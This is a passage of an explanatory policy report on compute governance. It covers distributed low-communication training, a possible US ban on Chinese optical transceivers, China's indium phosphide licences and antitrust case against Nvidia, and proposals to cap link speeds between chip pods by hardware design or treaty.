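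The accelerators in a group therefore have to split the model, and DiLoCo does not reduce the resulting traffic. In the worked example, tensor parallelism sends 226 GB per accelerator in every step, which would take half an hour at 1 Gb/s. Pipeline traffic is much lighter, at about 1 GB per step, but is still eight times the averaged gradient exchange. DiLoCo relieves the scale-out network between groups, but a cap on scale-up links would slow a DiLoCo run about as much as an ordinary one.

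Some developers split a single model across slow links. Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, using a pipeline and compressing its activations up to 100-fold. Larger models suit pipelines better, because doubling the width of a layer quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data that passes to the next layer. However, compression errors may build up from stage to stage. Rahman estimates, on conservative assumptions, that an eight-stage pipeline would get only 56% of the value of its computing.

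### The largest runs over slow links

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed INTELLECT-1, Pluralis's model and Nous Research's Consilience 40B as the largest models pretrained over the internet. Training each one took between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4, one of the largest models at the time.

The best-known run since then is *Covenant-72B* (2026). Groups around the world, at most 20 at a time, used SparseLoCo to train the 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. They could join or leave during the run, and an incentive scheme rewarded them according to the updates they sent. Rahman puts the total at 4.8 × 10^23 operations and says the groups spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. In May 2026 it was still the largest published run based on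 DiLoCo, though it used an eightieth of the computing that went into Llama 3 405B.

Bandwidth doesn't explain most of this gap. Epoch AI expects that existing methods could support much larger runs, but doubts that internet projects can gather enough chips. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the training speed of a leading data centre. The computing used for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in roughly five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to do so this decade.

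Large companies have other reasons to spread out their training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites the difficulty of getting five gigawatts of power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Companies that can afford such sites can also afford fast fibre between them, so they don't depend on DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google's method mainly as a way to keep training through hardware failures and use spare chips wherever they are.

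### How reinforcement learning changes the demand

Developers now follow pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers usually takes more accelerator time than calculating the gradients, because memory speed limits how fast a model can produce text.

Different machines can write different answers without communicating. They receive updated parameters and send back text, which is far less data. Training works with answers from a version of the model two to five updates old, so machines can keep writing while new parameters arrive.

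Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part, and those that wrote answers did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. At two bytes per parameter, each update would be 64 GB, which a 1 Gb/s connection can deliver in under nine minutes.

The approach gets harder with bigger models. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 with one byte per parameter takes up 671 GB, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight H100s, and takes an hour and a half to send at 1 Gb/s. To produce text at a reasonable speed, each machine that generates answers would have to be a small cluster with fast internal links. Updating the model also needs links as fast as those for pretraining, although for a smaller share of the total work. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces the need for a fast scale-out network across a whole site but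 makes scale-up links more valuable. Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules aimed at large pretraining runs become less effective as more progress comes from reasoning methods. The same argument applies to limits on the networks those runs use.

### Do these methods defeat limits on bandwidth?

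*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that low-communication methods weaken one of the main attractions of regulating AI through its hardware, which is that large clusters are few and easy to find. Rahman goes further and considers bandwidth caps likely to fail. He simulated a developer whose sites each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s and communicate at 100 Mb/s, 4,000 times slower than a 400 Gb/s network card. The last column gives the size of a well-designed single-cluster run that would produce an equally good model.

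| Training computing, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The table also supports the opposite view, that the losses grow with scale. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the size of the equivalent run by only about three. One reason is that the sites' copies of the model diverge. Another is that small sites have only enough memory for a small model, which the developer then has to train on far more text than is efficient. The simulation also allows up to two years for training and assumes an unlimited supply of good text.

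Both problems come from having many small sites rather than from slow links. Rahman puts the cost of 10^25 operations at $13 million with 1 Gb/s links, $31 million at 100 Mb/s and $119 million at 30 Mb/s. It then jumps to $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. To stop such a run by limiting the links between sites, a government would have to cap them below the speed of many home internet connections. A cap that only halved or quartered the speed of data-centre links would hardly affect the traffic between DiLoCo groups.

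A developer with a few large clusters is in a much better position than one with hundreds of small sites. Eight groups of 2,048 accelerators each could probably train a large model together with between zero and 50% more computing. A company with plenty of chips could manage that. It would be a greater burden for a Chinese company that is short of chips, which would also still need good links inside each group.

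The estimates for hundreds of groups are much less certain. Rahman's simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters. The penalty shrinks with larger models and grows with more groups, and no published experiment has tested both effects at that scale. Covenant-72B comes closest, but nobody has trained the same model in a single cluster to measure the penalty.

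## What happens when supply to American clusters is restricted?

American companies own many of the world's largest training clusters but depend on other countries for some of the parts that connect them. The US government may soon restrict this supply itself by banning new Chinese transceivers. China already requires licences to export indium phosphide, the material in most transceiver lasers, and has opened an antitrust case against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, the InfiniBand maker. These actions give some idea of how China might respond if the United States stopped supplying it with DSPs or switches.

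### How a ban on Chinese transceivers would work

Reuters reported on 4 August 2026 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials fear that China could use the modules to steal data, install malware or disrupt American data centres. Three industry officials separately told Politico about the deliberations (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*). If the ban caused a shortage of transceivers, it would slow the building of AI training clusters, even though that is not its stated aim.

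The FCC would probably use its Covered List, which names equipment that the government has found to "pose an unacceptable risk to the national security of the United States" (FCC, 2026). Most electronic devices that emit radio-frequency energy, even by accident, need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them, and equipment on the list can't get that authorisation. The FCC can add products to the list only after a national security agency, or a panel of such agencies, makes a formal finding.

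Existing models would have some protection. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a law firm's guide to the list, explains that devices authorised before a listing can stay on sale, but any new model or variant needs a new authorisation. The FCC left old authorisations in place when it adopted this system in November 2022. But since October 2025 it has had a procedure for restricting previously authorised equipment.

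The FCC's list originally named companies such as Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and then adding consumer routers, power inverters and robots. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), another law firm's analysis, expects transceivers to follow this pattern. In the recent listings, "foreign-produced" depends on where a company makes the product, not on who owns the company. If transceivers were listed the same way, those an American firm makes in Malaysia would need special permission, just like a Chinese firm's.

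The table compares three ways to define the banned product. Each entry applies to new models.

| Definition | Innolight module made in China | Innolight module made in Thailand | American company's module made in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Made by a listed Chinese company | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Made outside the United States | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked without special permission |

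Cignal AI argues that companies could easily get around a rule based on country of origin, because Innolight and other Chinese makers are expanding in Thailand and Indonesia. This is true under the first definition but not the third. A rule that names companies would avoid hurting American firms with foreign factories. However, officials would have to decide whether it covers TeraHop, the brand Innolight uses outside China, or an Innolight module that Cisco sells under its own name.

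The third definition would be the most disruptive, but the government could soften it. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security have granted "conditional approvals" for some drones and routers. Applicants seeking approval for the robots and inverters listed in July must disclose their supply chain and present a detailed plan to move production to the United States. The government also narrowed its listing of power inverters three weeks after announcing it, so a transceiver ban might also change soon after publication.

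### Where the ban stands

The Pentagon acted before the FCC. In October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended adding eight companies, including Innolight and Eoptolink, to the department's list of Chinese military companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The department added Innolight in June 2026. The listing restricts defence procurement but does not stop Microsoft or Google from buying Innolight's transceivers for their own data centres.

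Congress is considering another narrow measure. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a bill introduced on 25 September to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. Its sponsors are Republican senators John Cornyn and Dave McCormick and Democratic senators John Fetterman and Ruben Gallego. The bill would affect far fewer clusters than an import ban because it covers only equipment the government installs in its own systems.

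Industry has lobbied against the wider ban. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, wrote to the FCC on 13 August asking it not to list transceivers. AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that Microsoft and a few other firms met White House science and national security officials within weeks of the first news. Microsoft has 35 American data centres under construction and another 134 planned. John Miller, ITI's general counsel, said a ban could nearly halt construction, because companies have already bought AI chips that would sit idle without transceivers.

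The administration may settle for a much weaker rule. Morgan Stanley told clients in October that officials were considering a ban on Chinese transceivers that carry 3.2 Tb/s, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed that this threshold was under discussion. Manufacturers don't expect to make such modules in large numbers until 2028, and data centres would install most of them from 2029. Chinese modules of 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s, which today's clusters use, would remain legal.

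Even after 2028, a buyer could replace one 3.2 Tb/s link with two Chinese 1.6 Tb/s links, though this would take more switch ports and fibre. Innolight has said it is taking part in a 2.4 Tb/s project for Google, which would fall below the threshold. A ban of this kind would push American buyers towards other suppliers for the next generation, but they could still buy the parts they need now.

By early December 2026 the FCC had not announced a ban on Chinese transceivers. In Schuman (2026), *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, the technology consultant Aman Mahapatra calls a ban quite likely because the agency has already used the same procedure against several other products. But Cignal AI doubted in August that a ban would last, noting that the administration had exempted transceivers from tariffs in 2025.

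No agency has announced a general ban on Chinese switches and servers. According to Cignal AI, the Commerce Department shelved restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment after the trade truce of October 2025. But the FCC could still block some switches because of the parts they contain. CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the FCC voted on 22 July to bar devices containing key hardware from companies it considers security risks. Li (2026), in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, describes a framework under which the FCC examines chips, modules and firmware as well as the finished product.

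If the FCC listed Innolight, it could refuse to authorise an American switch with Innolight's optics built in. A switch sold without transceivers would probably not be affected. TrendForce warns in an analysis published by I-Connect007 that the ban could extend to co-packaged and near-packaged optics, so designs that avoid a DSP shortage might still fall under it.

### Is there a security risk?

Cignal AI denies there is any genuine security risk. A transceiver has no connection of its own to the outside world and can't store or analyse the traffic that passes through it. The host switch or server manages it. Many operators also encrypt traffic before it reaches the transceiver, so even if a module could copy data, it would get only ciphertext.

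Encryption addresses the fear of spying better than the fear of sabotage. Transceivers contain a small controller that runs firmware, and encryption does not stop a module from shutting down. An attacker would need a trigger, such as a date set in the firmware or a pattern hidden in the signal. Consultants whom Schuman interviewed considered the danger valid but hypothetical. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, points out that Washington has offered no evidence that Chinese transceivers pose such threats.

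A simpler danger is that China could stop shipping optical transceivers. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* reports that two makers of network equipment suspected the administration's real aim was to remove this choke point. This argument doesn't depend on hidden malware, and China's share of production makes it hard to dismiss. However, a ban would cause some of the shortage it was supposed to prevent.

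Officials also want to avoid repeating their experience with Huawei, whose equipment became embedded in American telecom networks. Cignal AI objects that only about $150 million of Huawei equipment was ever installed in the United States. By Cignal AI's estimates, Innolight sells about ten times that much to American cloud companies every quarter. But officials might act early because the FCC estimated that replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $5 billion, far more than the original price of the equipment. Transceivers are much easier to replace because technicians can unplug them, provided that other suppliers can make enough new ones.

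### How long would replacing Chinese supply take?

Several estimates suggest that replacement would take years, although they describe different tasks:

- American firms could not provide enough modules within 12 to 24 months, according to Science and Technology Daily, which draws on Counterpoint Research.
- Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer with its main factories in Thailand, would need "years" to replace the three Chinese makers most exposed to a ban, according to Cignal AI.
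- Fierce Network's two vendors thought a rushed American operation would take two to three years. Moving the whole supply chain to the United States might take five to ten.

A ban that allowed modules from Thailand and Malaysia would be much easier to comply with than one that required American production. One vendor told Fierce Network that nobody makes transceivers in the United States in any volume.

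Assembly and testing are the hardest parts to expand, along with the trials that customers run before they approve a new supplier. Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker, had $81 million of data-centre optical revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow 32-fold to match Innolight's $2.6 billion. A vendor cited by Fierce Network worried more about lasers, because it said most come through China. Cignal AI disagrees, and sales figures support its view, since American and Japanese firms earn about nine-tenths of the revenue from lasers for fast modules. Lasers are still in short supply, so extra assembly lines alone would not make up the shortfall.

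Shortages would matter more than higher prices. Manufacturers expect transceivers made in America to cost about 25% more, which would add $375 million to the $1.5 billion of transceivers in Huang's example of a 250,000-GPU cluster. If each GPU costs $40,000, the GPUs cost $10 billion, and the increase is less than 4% of that. A large cloud company could absorb the extra cost much more easily than a delay of several months. One vendor warned that smaller buyers might lose out because cloud companies would outbid them for scarce transceivers.

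Operators could also use fewer transceivers. In Nvidia's parts list for GB300 racks, half of the transceivers connect switches to one another. Cutting those links to a seventh of full capacity, the ratio Meta used in the top layer of its Llama 3 network, would save about 43% of all transceivers. Meta's dense model trained well on such a network. A mixture-of-experts model that sends tokens across the whole cluster would slow down more, unless engineers kept its experts close together.

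A shortage of two-fifths would therefore not leave two-fifths of the GPUs idle. Companies could also use DiLoCo to train models across separate groups of accelerators, or use more racks to run finished models, since the NVLink connections inside a rack are copper. Miller's warning of a near halt fits a sudden loss of all Chinese modules, including current ones, better than a ban on new module designs. Even that limited ban would gradually tighten supply, because makers revise their 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s designs to cut costs, and each revision might need a new authorisation.

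The 3.2 Tb/s threshold would give manufacturers roughly two years to prepare, about as long as the shortest estimate for a rushed expansion. They may still hesitate to expand. Cignal AI points out that contract manufacturers would need to invest heavily and trust that Washington would not reverse the rule six months later.

### China's licences for indium phosphide

Silicon is a poor material for lasers because electricity passing through it produces mostly heat. Indium phosphide can support thin layers that turn current into light efficiently, at the wavelengths that travel best through fibre. Manufacturers grow a large crystal of it, slice the crystal into polished discs called substrates, and deposit the light-emitting layers on top. They then etch the layers into lasers and cut each disc into thousands of chips. Fast photodetectors also use indium phosphide, and silicon photonics modules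 still need it for their lasers.

On 4 February 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce and customs agency issued Announcement No. 10, which required licenses to export indium phosphide, with immediate effect. An extra 10% American tariff on Chinese goods took effect the same day. The announcement also covered trimethylindium and triethylindium, two chemicals that manufacturers use to deposit semiconductor layers, and products of four other metals, including bismuth, which is used in the Faraday rotator crystals that protect lasers from reflected light.

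The rule covers exports to every country but does not ban them. Exporters must tell the ministry who will use the material and for what, and Chinese regulations give the ministry 45 working days to decide whether to approve the export. The ministry can therefore delay exports to particular customers without publicly refusing them, and it learns a great deal about foreign laser makers' supply chains from the applications.

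AXT, a Californian company that makes substrates in Beijing, was affected most directly. Its indium phosphide revenue was $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, while it waited for export permits. That revenue rose to $13.1 million in the third quarter after some permits arrived. The company then expected total sales of $27 million to $30 million in the fourth quarter, but warned in January 2026 that it would fall several million dollars short because it had received fewer permits than it had hoped. The permit requirement made deliveries irregular and hard to plan around, although exports continued.

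Laser makers could also buy substrates from two Japanese companies, Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals, which make them outside China. These two companies and AXT supplied about 90% of the world market at the start of the decade. JX announced two expansions during 2025. Coherent, which makes its own lasers, increased its total revenue by 23% to $5.8 billion in the financial year to June 2025, even though Chinese licensing applied for nearly five months of that year. It has moved some production in Texas and Sweden to six-inch wafers, which have four times the area of three-inch ones.

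Coherent's growth shows that licensing did not cripple the company, but strong demand from AI could have hidden lost sales. It is also difficult to tell how much of any increase in substrate prices came from the licences, because companies buy substrates under private contracts and demand was rising anyway.

The trade truce brought only indirect relief. In November 2025 China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year, along with its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not suspend the February notice on indium. In August 2026 TrendForce still regarded indium as a likely tool of retaliation and warned that tighter exports of indium phosphide wafers could worsen any transceiver shortage.

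China could go further by restricting indium metal, which the February notice left out. China refines about 70% of the world's supply, and Japanese substrate makers need the metal too. But wider controls would give other countries more reason to refine their own indium, and Japanese factories could probably outbid other users for the remaining supply because each laser contains so little of the metal.

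### The case against Nvidia

Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox in April 2020. The deal needed China's approval because both companies had large sales there. China's antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), agreed on conditions that protected Chinese customers and rival chip makers:

- Nvidia had to keep supplying China with its GPU accelerators, Mellanox's fast network equipment and the related software, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
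- It could not force customers to buy the GPUs and network equipment together.
- The network equipment had to keep working with other companies' accelerators, and Nvidia's GPUs with other companies' network equipment.

US export controls later made the first condition hard to meet. From 2022 Nvidia sold Chinese customers slower versions of the GPUs it sold elsewhere, which a regulator could call discrimination. Some InfiniBand switches may also need a US licence. Nvidia has told investors that Chinese regulators are examining whether its compliance with US controls discriminates unfairly against customers in China.

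SAMR opened its investigation on 9 December 2024, a week after the United States tightened controls on chips and memory. On 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law and the 2020 conditions. Nvidia said it complied with the law. The timing suggests that Beijing was using the case to gain an advantage in the talks, although the two countries' rules do conflict.

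Chinese law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's sales in the previous year for the most serious breaches of this kind. If SAMR counted only sales in China, which were about $17 billion in Nvidia's 2025 financial year, the maximum would be $1.7 billion. Nvidia could afford that, but it would find it harder to deal with an order to change how it sells network equipment or to restore supplies that American law forbids.

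After the truce, the White House announced that China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies, including antitrust cases. This was an American account of a political promise, not a ruling by SAMR, and it is unclear whether SAMR has formally closed the Nvidia case. The supply conditions are separate from the investigations and apply until SAMR agrees to lift them, which Nvidia could request after six years, in April 2026. The US decision to allow some H200 sales has eased the conflict over GPUs but not ended it, because Nvidia's newer chips remain restricted.

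### What retaliation would mean for a US control

A US ban on DSP exports would invite the most direct retaliation, because Chinese factories put American DSPs into modules for American clusters, and China could withhold those modules. If Chinese firms earn 60% of the world's revenue from AI transceivers and also supply the whole Chinese market, they provide nearly half of what other countries buy. The United States might need two to three years to replace the Chinese modules, about as long as China would probably need to produce its own DSPs for 800 Gb/s modules.

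Such a reply would also be very expensive for China. Innolight earned 87% of its 2024 revenue abroad and Eoptolink 78%, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Cignal AI compares the situation to "mutually assured destruction". Beijing could instead hurt American suppliers without closing Chinese factories, for example by issuing indium phosphide licences more slowly or opening a new antitrust case.

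An exemption for DSPs that return from China inside finished modules would depend on the Chinese government, because American officials need its cooperation to check how a company in China uses its imports. If it refused, the United States would have to either trust the module makers or cut off its own supply of modules.

China is less able to retaliate in kind against a control on switch chips, because American companies can build the finished switches in Taiwan, Malaysia or Mexico. It could still act against the companies involved, for example through its market regulator, SAMR. In January 2021, SAMR allowed Cisco to buy Acacia on condition that it keep supplying Chinese customers with DSPs for long-distance links. SAMR also attached conditions when Broadcom, the leading maker of switch chips, bought the software company VMware, and it might be able to use those conditions against Broadcom.

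The order of events therefore matters more for DSPs than for switches. If the United States first built up module assembly outside China, for example while a 3.2 Tb/s import ban took effect, it could later restrict DSP exports with much less risk to its own clusters. But Chinese chip designers would have the same years to prepare, and an 800 Gb/s DSP is already feasible on a 7 nm process. By the time a DSP ban became safe for American buyers, it might affect only the fastest Chinese modules.

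## Could link speed be limited by design or by treaty?

Export controls limit who can buy a chip. Some researchers and officials would instead let people own powerful chips but stop them from connecting thousands together to train a large model. This might work because accelerators running a finished model need fast links to one another, but only text has to pass in and out of the group. Groups training a model together also have to exchange gradients, which are vastly larger.

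### What BIS asked for in 2023

In the October 2023 rule that dropped the 600 GB/s test, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from using controlled chips together in large numbers. The bureau could then exempt products with such a limit from the chip controls.

In an example BIS gave, a manufacturer would sell up to 256 accelerators as a set, with their processors and network cards. Links inside the set would be fast, but no more than 1 GB/s could pass in or out. Limiting one direction would be enough, because sets that train together have to both send and receive. Each device would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key that the owner can't extract. The owner could train small and medium-sized models but not the largest. BIS also asked how long such a product would take to develop, what it would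 cost and whether anyone would want it.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a working paper on the question in January 2024. Its subtitle repeats BIS's wording (Longterm Wiki, *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) credits the RAND paper with the term "fixed set" for a group of chips like the one in BIS's example. RAND also proposed a digital licence that the chip itself checks and that expires after a certain amount of computing.

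The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, supported the idea. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, suggested that chips could require remote approval when they detect that they are in a cluster above a certain size or link speed. They argued that leading chips already contain much of the security hardware needed for this. Their demonstration ran a protected model on ordinary Intel processors, so it did not test a limit on links.

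The chip industry was warier of the rule as a whole. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) told BIS that export controls were leading foreign customers to "design out" American parts, even when the rules did not affect those customers. A chip with a built-in lock would give them another reason to do so.

### How a pod would work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapts the fixed set for a treaty, such as one between the United States and China. This version puts the limit in the network equipment instead of the chip, so it would work with accelerators that companies already own. The paper proposes pods of 128 chips, with links of 400 Gb/s or more inside each pod and 1 Mb/s in each direction between pods, which is 1/8,000 of BIS's 1 GB/s.

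To arrive at 1 Mb/s, they compared what Llama 3 405B needs to run with what it needs to train:

- **Running the model.** Sixteen GPUs can read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second, so 128 could read 40,000. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s.
- **Training the model.** Each pod holds one copy of the model and has to exchange about 810 GB of gradients in every 6.2-second step, or 131 GB/s one-way. This is 1.5 million times as much.

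Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo can shrink the second figure. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which cuts the figure to 13 MB/s. They set the limit about 100 times lower than that, at 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s).

At that speed, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days. The paper therefore suggests a physical switch that allows fast transfers at intervals of, say, 48 hours. A developer might try to exchange gradients during these windows, but each pod would have trained alone for about 28,000 steps by then, compared with 500 at most in typical DiLoCo runs. Allowing fast transfers only into the pod would prevent this exchange, since a pod can load a model without sending one out.

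O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible design, in which each chip limits how many other chips it communicates with. A regulator could raise the limit for an owner with permission to train a larger model. This would suit companies whose needs change, but an attacker who learned to forge the regulator's instructions could remove the limit.

### How much slower would training be?

When an exchange takes longer than the computing it overlaps with:

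slowdown = time for one exchange ÷ computing time between exchanges

At 1 Mb/s, sending 8.1 GB of compressed gradients takes 64,800 seconds. A hundred steps of computing take 620 seconds, so training runs about 105 times slower. The table shows the same calculation for other cases. The third row uses the 146-fold compression achieved in a 72-billion-parameter run and the longest usual interval between exchanges.

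| Link out of each pod, one-way | Training method | One exchange | Computing between exchanges | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | Ordinary | 75 days | 6.2 seconds | About 1 million times |
| 1 Mb/s | 100 times less data, every 100 steps | 18 hours | 10 minutes | 105 times |
| 1 Mb/s | 146 times less data, every 500 steps | 12 hours | 52 minutes | 14 times |
| 1 GB/s | Ordinary | 13.5 minutes | 6.2 seconds | 131 times |
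| 1 GB/s | 100 times less data, every 100 steps | 8 seconds | 10 minutes | None |

The computing for Llama 3 405B takes about 67 days on 16,384 H100s. A 105-fold slowdown would extend this to 19 years, and a 14-fold slowdown to two and a half years. Neither figure includes the efficiency lost by splitting the run among 128 pods. A smaller model would hardly reduce the slowdown, because it has fewer gradients to send but also takes less time to compute.

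BIS's example limit would have worked well against ordinary training but would not slow DiLoCo. The developer would mainly lose efficiency by dividing the run among 64 sets, which by Epoch AI's rough rule would take a little over twice as much computing. The limit looked much stronger in October 2023, a month before Google researchers published DiLoCo.

Developers could also use pipeline parallelism between pods. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, for a model designed to keep traffic between pods small, a 1 Mb/s link could carry the activations of 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

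### How could inspectors check the links?

The simplest method is for inspectors to check the cables on random visits, while cameras monitor the network between visits. Scher and Thiergart think switches that visibly show whether a pod is in its fast or slow mode could be ready in under two years. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for distributed training.

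Inspectors could also measure the traffic that leaves each pod. Nvidia's network management software already collects detailed information about a cluster's layout, but the operator controls that software and could falsify its reports. Inspectors would need a separate, sealed meter, which could count the data without reading it.

Some researchers hope to use classifiers to identify training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that such classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly so they can record what permitted work looks like. Because those inspectors would learn valuable secrets, they might have to live on site with limited contact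 with their own government.

Restrictions built into the chip would reduce the need for visits. A chip could encrypt everything it sends, and a regulator could give the decryption keys only to other chips in the same pod. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic, and Nvidia says its Blackwell GPUs can protect NVLink traffic too. But today the owner controls the encryption, so a regulator would still need to manage the keys in a way the owner could not override.

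In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module that would stop a chip from working without approved software and a valid licence. CNAS (2024) said later versions could be tamper-proof enough to "make physical inspections less necessary".

| Check | How ready it is | What an inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Possible now; special switches in under two years | Number and layout of chips |
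| Sealed traffic meters | Probably a modest change to existing equipment | Amount and timing of data |
| Recognising workloads | Works with cooperative operators; unproven against evasion | Power and traffic patterns, and briefly the code |
| Locks in new chips | Two to five years to develop and bring into wide use, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Which chips connect to one another |

The last estimate may be optimistic. Ansari cites a forecast that similar on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. He finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also argues that these mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections.

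Breaking the limit might take only a few altered devices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that one compromised chip in each pod could act as a bridge, passing the pod's combined gradients to other pods. In a cluster of 16,384 chips, this would require tampering with 128, or fewer than 1%. If the lock costs $100,000 per chip to defeat, that would add only $12.8 million to the price of an illegal run. Cameras would help, since the bridges still need a path out of each pod.

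A more ordinary problem is that chips break. Operators of large clusters replace them constantly, and a pod that rejects every unfamiliar chip would shrink with each failure. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement among the unsolved questions. Replacement is easier to secure if the limit is in the network, because an inspector can watch a technician swap one chip for another.

### Do today's models fit in a pod?

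Pods of 128 chips looked generous in 2024, when most operators ran models on servers of eight GPUs. Large mixture-of-experts models now run best on much bigger groups, such as the 256 to 384 chips that Huawei has used for DeepSeek's models. A limit of 128 would make these models slower or more expensive to run, but it would not stop anyone from running them.

These models also produce text much faster than Llama 3 405B. Each chip that generated answers in Huawei's test produced 1,943 tokens per second, so 128 of them would send out about 4.2 Mb/s at 17 bits per token, four times the proposed limit. Scher and Thiergart expect compression to reduce a token to less than one bit, which would keep the output under the limit if it worked at that speed. Otherwise the limit would have to rise to about 4 Mb/s, and the 105-fold slowdown would fall to 26-fold.

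Images, audio and video are harder to accommodate because their files are much larger than text files. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing most pods to produce only text and supervising the others more closely. They accept that this would be costly.

Making pods larger has a drawback, because a pod can train a model by itself. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved in training Llama 3 405B, 128 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, 4% of what that model needed. The same number of Blackwell GPUs, running at the same share of their theoretical speed, could perform about 3.7 × 10^24, as much as DeepSeek used for V3. A pod of 1,024 Blackwells, matching the chip count of Huawei's machine, could perform eight times that. A treaty would therefore do better to define pods by their total arithmetic speed than by their number of chips, and to lower the number of chips allowed as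 chips improve.

### Will new training methods get round the limit?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that distributed training undermines the case for fixed sets. This objection is strong against BIS's 1 GB/s limit but weaker against 1 Mb/s, because Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic before choosing that limit. They also expect inspectors to adjust it as methods improve.

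The limit can't be lowered much further, though, because a pod still has to receive prompts and send answers as compressed text. If developers learn to train with 100 times less communication than Scher and Thiergart assumed, only much better text compression would restore the gap between the link speed needed for training and the speed needed for answering prompts.

A change in how models are trained could matter more. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if developers spend most of their computing on generating text for models to learn from, isolated pods could do that work without breaking any limit. A much smaller cluster could then train on the text. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because 1 Mb/s is far too slow to send frequent model updates to the pods that write answers. Pods that could load a new version every 48 hours would still be useful, but less efficient.

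The limit would therefore be most effective against large pretraining runs. To also cover reinforcement learning, an agreement would need rules on how often pods can load a model and what they do with the text they generate.

### Would anyone accept locked hardware?

Buyers have reason to worry about a chip that a foreign government can restrict. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American politicians proposed tracking features for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A Chinese company choosing between a locked Nvidia pod and an unlocked Huawei system might prefer the Huawei system even if its chips were slower.

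One reply from supporters of locks is that many buyers would otherwise get no chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments would have less need to extend export controls to more countries if they were confident about how buyers use chips. In December 2024, CNAS proposed exempting chips with built-in governance features from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, would tighten controls only on chips that lack security certification, and lists fixed sets as one way to meet its goals.

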